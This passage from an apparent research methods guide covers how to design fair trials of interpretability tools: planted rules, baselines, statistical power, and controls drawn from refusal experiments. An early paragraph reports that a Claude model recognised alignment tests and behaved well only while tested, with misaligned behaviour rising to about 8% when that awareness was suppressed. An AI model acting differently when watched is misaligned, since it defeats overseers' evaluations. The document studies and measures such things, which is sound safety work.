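The target is the behaviour or mechanism that a team tries to explain. Two of the largest interpretability teams have recently changed how they choose targets. Google DeepMind's team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It now starts from a safety problem and looks for a proxy task, a task with an objective measure of success, where succeeding would be evidence of progress on that problem.

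Much of the paper's reasoning comes from the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but couldn't tell how useful a slightly lower error was. It learned far more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. The paper also gives an example where partial understanding was enough. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for this test awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

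Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later, in Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). The team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. It now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. Another is that investigations of real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems, often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. These reasons make working tools more urgent, but they aren't evidence that the current ones work.

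Other researchers still defend trying to explain whole networks. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi, compares it to a crossword, where every answer narrows down the ones around it, so explaining everything may be easier than explaining only the parts one cares about. He also suspects that "deception" consists of smaller mechanisms that a search for the broad concept would miss. A commenter on DeepMind's post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, judging methods against black-box baselines selects those that pass the test, whether or not they produce understanding.

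DeepMind's team accepts that more ambitious goals might succeed with enough time, so the disagreement is largely about whether partial explanations accumulate. A three-month project could test this. A language model would describe 200 neurons twice, once from example texts alone and once from example texts plus descriptions of connected neurons. If the second set of descriptions is no better at predicting activations on new text, that is evidence against the crossword argument.

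A practical task is the better target for comparing tools because it has a clear outcome. The team can partly answer the objection about understanding by also scoring whether the investigator names the right fields. A target is a poor choice if no plausible result would change what anyone does next.

### A known answer and a fair rival

The team can plant a rule in a model or study something the model already does. Planted rules are better for a first comparison because they come with a complete answer key and the team can make as many new ones as it needs. Existing behaviour is closer to what auditors face, but it usually comes without a complete answer key.

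The difficulty of the rules affects how much a tool can improve accuracy. In Pando, investigators without a tool were 94.4% accurate on rules with one field, so no tool could add more than 5.6 points. On rules with four fields, nearly every method scored between 57% and 61%. Relevance patching helped most on rules with two or three fields, where it added about 6.5 points. The team should use rules of that size, though its claim will then cover only such rules.

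Each model needs its own rule, since 40 models with the same rule would show only how well the tool finds that rule. The models must also follow their rules. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that were over 95% accurate on validation data. They trained the models on about 1,000 different phrasings and tested them on a phrasing left out of training, so that the models couldn't rely on the layout. If a model fails such a test, or can no longer hold an ordinary conversation, the team should replace it before trying any tool on it.

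Two or three methods are enough, because each needs its own controls. Testing more also makes it more likely that one will win by luck. If five variants are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear, on average, 2.3 points better than it is. The team can still try many variants if it picks one using practice models before the main trial.

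The simplest baseline is the same investigator with the same ten decisions and the same instructions, but no tool. A weaker baseline makes almost any tool look useful. Pando included a program that copied the answer of the most similar known example, and it was 65.1% accurate on models without explanations. Compared with that program, SAE features would seem to add almost 10 points, but they added nothing for an investigator who already had the examples.

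Asking the model for its reasons should be a second baseline, because an auditor would try that first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only after those fail. The team should record the hours spent on each method. If it spent three weeks tuning relevance patching and an afternoon writing questions for the model, the results will partly reflect the difference in effort.

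### The metric and the number of models

Accuracy on new applications is the most useful main metric, because an auditor wants to know what the model will do. The share of correctly named fields was more sensitive in Pando, so it makes a useful second metric. The team should choose the main metric before the trial and report both. The rules also need to accept and reject similar numbers of applicants, so that always giving the same answer scores badly on accuracy. Zhong and colleagues kept the share of "yes" answers between 40% and 60% for each rule.

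Pando's results help in deciding how many models to train. The average accuracy with relevance patching, over 240 models without explanations, had a 90% interval of 2.1 points either way. For an average over $n$ models whose scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the half-width of this interval is

$$w = \frac{1.645\,s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{2.1 \times \sqrt{240}}{1.645} \approx 20$$

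Accuracy therefore typically varied by about 20 points from model to model. With only 40 models, the interval would be about 5.2 points either way, which is enough to hide Pando's 4.7-point gain. If the team tested relevance patching on 40 models and the rival on 40 others, the two uncertainties would combine to widen the interval for the gain to 7.4 points either way.

Testing both methods on the same models helps because a hard rule lowers both scores. The team then calculates the gain for each model and averages the gains. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of $r$ across models, the standard deviation of the gains is

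$$s_{\text{gain}} = s\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

| Design | Standard deviation of the gain | 90% interval with 40 models per method | Models needed to detect a 4.7-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models for each method | 28 points | ±7.4 points | About 224 per method |
| Same models, $r = 0.5$ | 20 points | ±5.2 points | About 112 |
| Same models, $r = 0.8$ | 13 points | ±3.3 points | About 45 |
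| Same models, $r = 0.9$ | 9 points | ±2.3 points | About 23 |

The last column gives the number of models needed for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero. Even when both methods are tested on the same models, at a correlation of 0.5 the interval with 40 models is still wider than the gain. Pando's averages for rules of different sizes suggest that difficulty alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5. Giving both methods the same ten decisions should raise it further, but only a pilot can show by how much. The standard deviation estimated from a pilot of ten models can easily be off by a quarter, and the number of models needed by half, so the team should leave some margin.

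The number of models matters more than the number of predictions. Forty models with 90 new applications each give 3,600 predictions, but these aren't independent, because an investigator who misreads a model's rule can get many predictions about that model wrong. Treating them as independent would make the interval for a method's accuracy too narrow, at about 1.2 points either way.

Comparing two tools also requires an interval for the difference between them. Suppose one tool gains 4 points and another gains 3, each with an interval of 3.3 points either way. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the tools differ by 1 point, which may be due to chance.

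### Testing the measurement itself

A faulty measurement can produce a believable number. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes six such cases from research on how language models refuse requests. One case concerned whether the direction for refusing lies within the space spanned by three directions for moral content. The measure was the length of a direction's projection onto that space, which ranges from 0 if none of the direction lies there to 1 if all of it does.

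As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured moral directions that weren't used to build the space. These should have scored high, but at the last token before the reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). Because the measure couldn't separate moral directions from random ones at that token, a low score for refusal there would indicate an invalid measurement, not that the model's refusals have nothing to do with moral content.

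The likely cause is that activations at that token vary in few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the perpendicular directions that best describe how the activations spread. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. The ratio was 14.7 at the token before the reply and about 40 for activations averaged over the text of the request. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has about $\sqrt{3/d}$ of its length in any three of them. That is 0.27 for 40 dimensions and 0.45 for 14.7, which is about what the moral directions scored. The team can measure at a position where the positive control scores clearly higher than random directions, or use a different measure.

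Checking that the contributions of a model's components add up to the total can also reveal errors in how they were calculated. Reblitz-Richardson split what OLMo-3 writes along the refusal direction into contributions from each attention head and MLP layer. The contributions added up to 3.05 times the true total because the calculation skipped a step in which OLMo-3 normalises each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The original check missed the error because it only required the sum to be at least 0.90 of the total. An upper limit of 1.10 would have caught it. Including the normalisation brought the sum to 0.9999 of the total and raised the MLPs' share from 23% to 38%, which changed the conclusions.

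Patching can fail because the outcome has no room to change. When Reblitz-Richardson patched harmful content into Llama-3.1-8B's activations, refusal sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The same patch changed the model's moral judgements consistently, so the patch worked. But the model already refused 83–100% of these prompts, so refusal had little room to change. Prompts that the model refuses about half the time are a better choice.

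Saturation and a small sample together can make a decision look irreversible. In GPT-OSS-20B, writing reasons to comply into the model's reasoning changed none of seven refusals. By a common rule of thumb, the true rate after no successes in $n$ attempts could still be as high as $3/n$, or 43% here. Stronger reasons later changed 6 of 10.

A null control can also overturn an apparently positive result. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction had seemed to switch 23% of its replies between refusing and complying. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test and added random directions of the same length. This time the harmfulness direction switched no replies, while random directions switched many of the closely balanced ones, up to 61% at one strength and 83% at another. Switched replies were therefore not evidence that the direction represented harmfulness.

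This is one researcher's work on four models, and it established each failure on only one or two of them. No outside group has replicated it yet, so it doesn't show how common the failures are. But the checks take little computation, and their logic doesn't depend on those models.

The rental trial needs controls for the investigator as well as the tool. The team runs a positive control by giving the investigator the true fields in the same format as the relevance patching scores. If accuracy hardly rises, the trial could not detect the benefit of even a perfect tool, and the team should give the investigator more decisions or simpler rules. The team also runs a null control, using scores from a model with a different rule. If those help as much as the real scores, the gain comes from the extra text or its layout. The interpretability method may need its own null control, such as randomised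 weights for attribution maps or a frozen decoder for SAEs.

### Held-out cases and failures

The team should set aside some models and not examine them until it has fixed the methods, instructions and metric. Testing on new rules about rental applications is easy, but it can't show whether the tool works on other subjects. Testing on a new subject, such as loan decisions, is harder for the tool and takes more work to prepare. With 60 models, the team could use 15 for development, 30 for the main test and 15 for a test on loans, if the pilot shows that 30 are enough. The loan test is smaller, so it can detect a large drop in the tool's performance but not a modest one.

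In Pando's automated search for better methods, the final method beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on the car-buying models used for the search, but by only 1.4 points on the other two subjects and 0.8 on models with false explanations. These differences may be due to chance, but we would also expect such a drop if part of the gain came from tuning to the development models. If a team changes anything after seeing held-out results, those models become development data and the team needs new held-out models.

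Reporting every failed run makes a paper longer and less tidy, but leaving them out hides how many attempts it took to find the winning method. A good compromise is to keep a dated log of every change and the reason for it, describe the main failures in the paper, and publish the log with it. Readers can't judge the result if nine methods were tried and they learn about only three.

Reblitz-Richardson published such a log and kept withdrawn numbers next to their replacements. One withdrawn number was a difference of 1.03 between two models in how their refusals responded to added and removed harmful content. It shrank to 0.26 when the experiment moved from layer 16 to layer 12, because one model's decision was already fixed by layer 16. Saved results for individual cases also showed, without new runs, that a larger sample would not fix another measurement, a ratio with a saturated denominator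 and an interval from −2.3 to 4.9.

A negative result is worth publishing if the controls worked. If the investigator did much better with the true fields but gained less than 3 points from relevance patching, other auditors have a good reason not to use the tool on similar rules. If the true fields didn't help either, the trial can't show whether relevance patching helps, and the report should present it as a failed test, not as evidence against the method.
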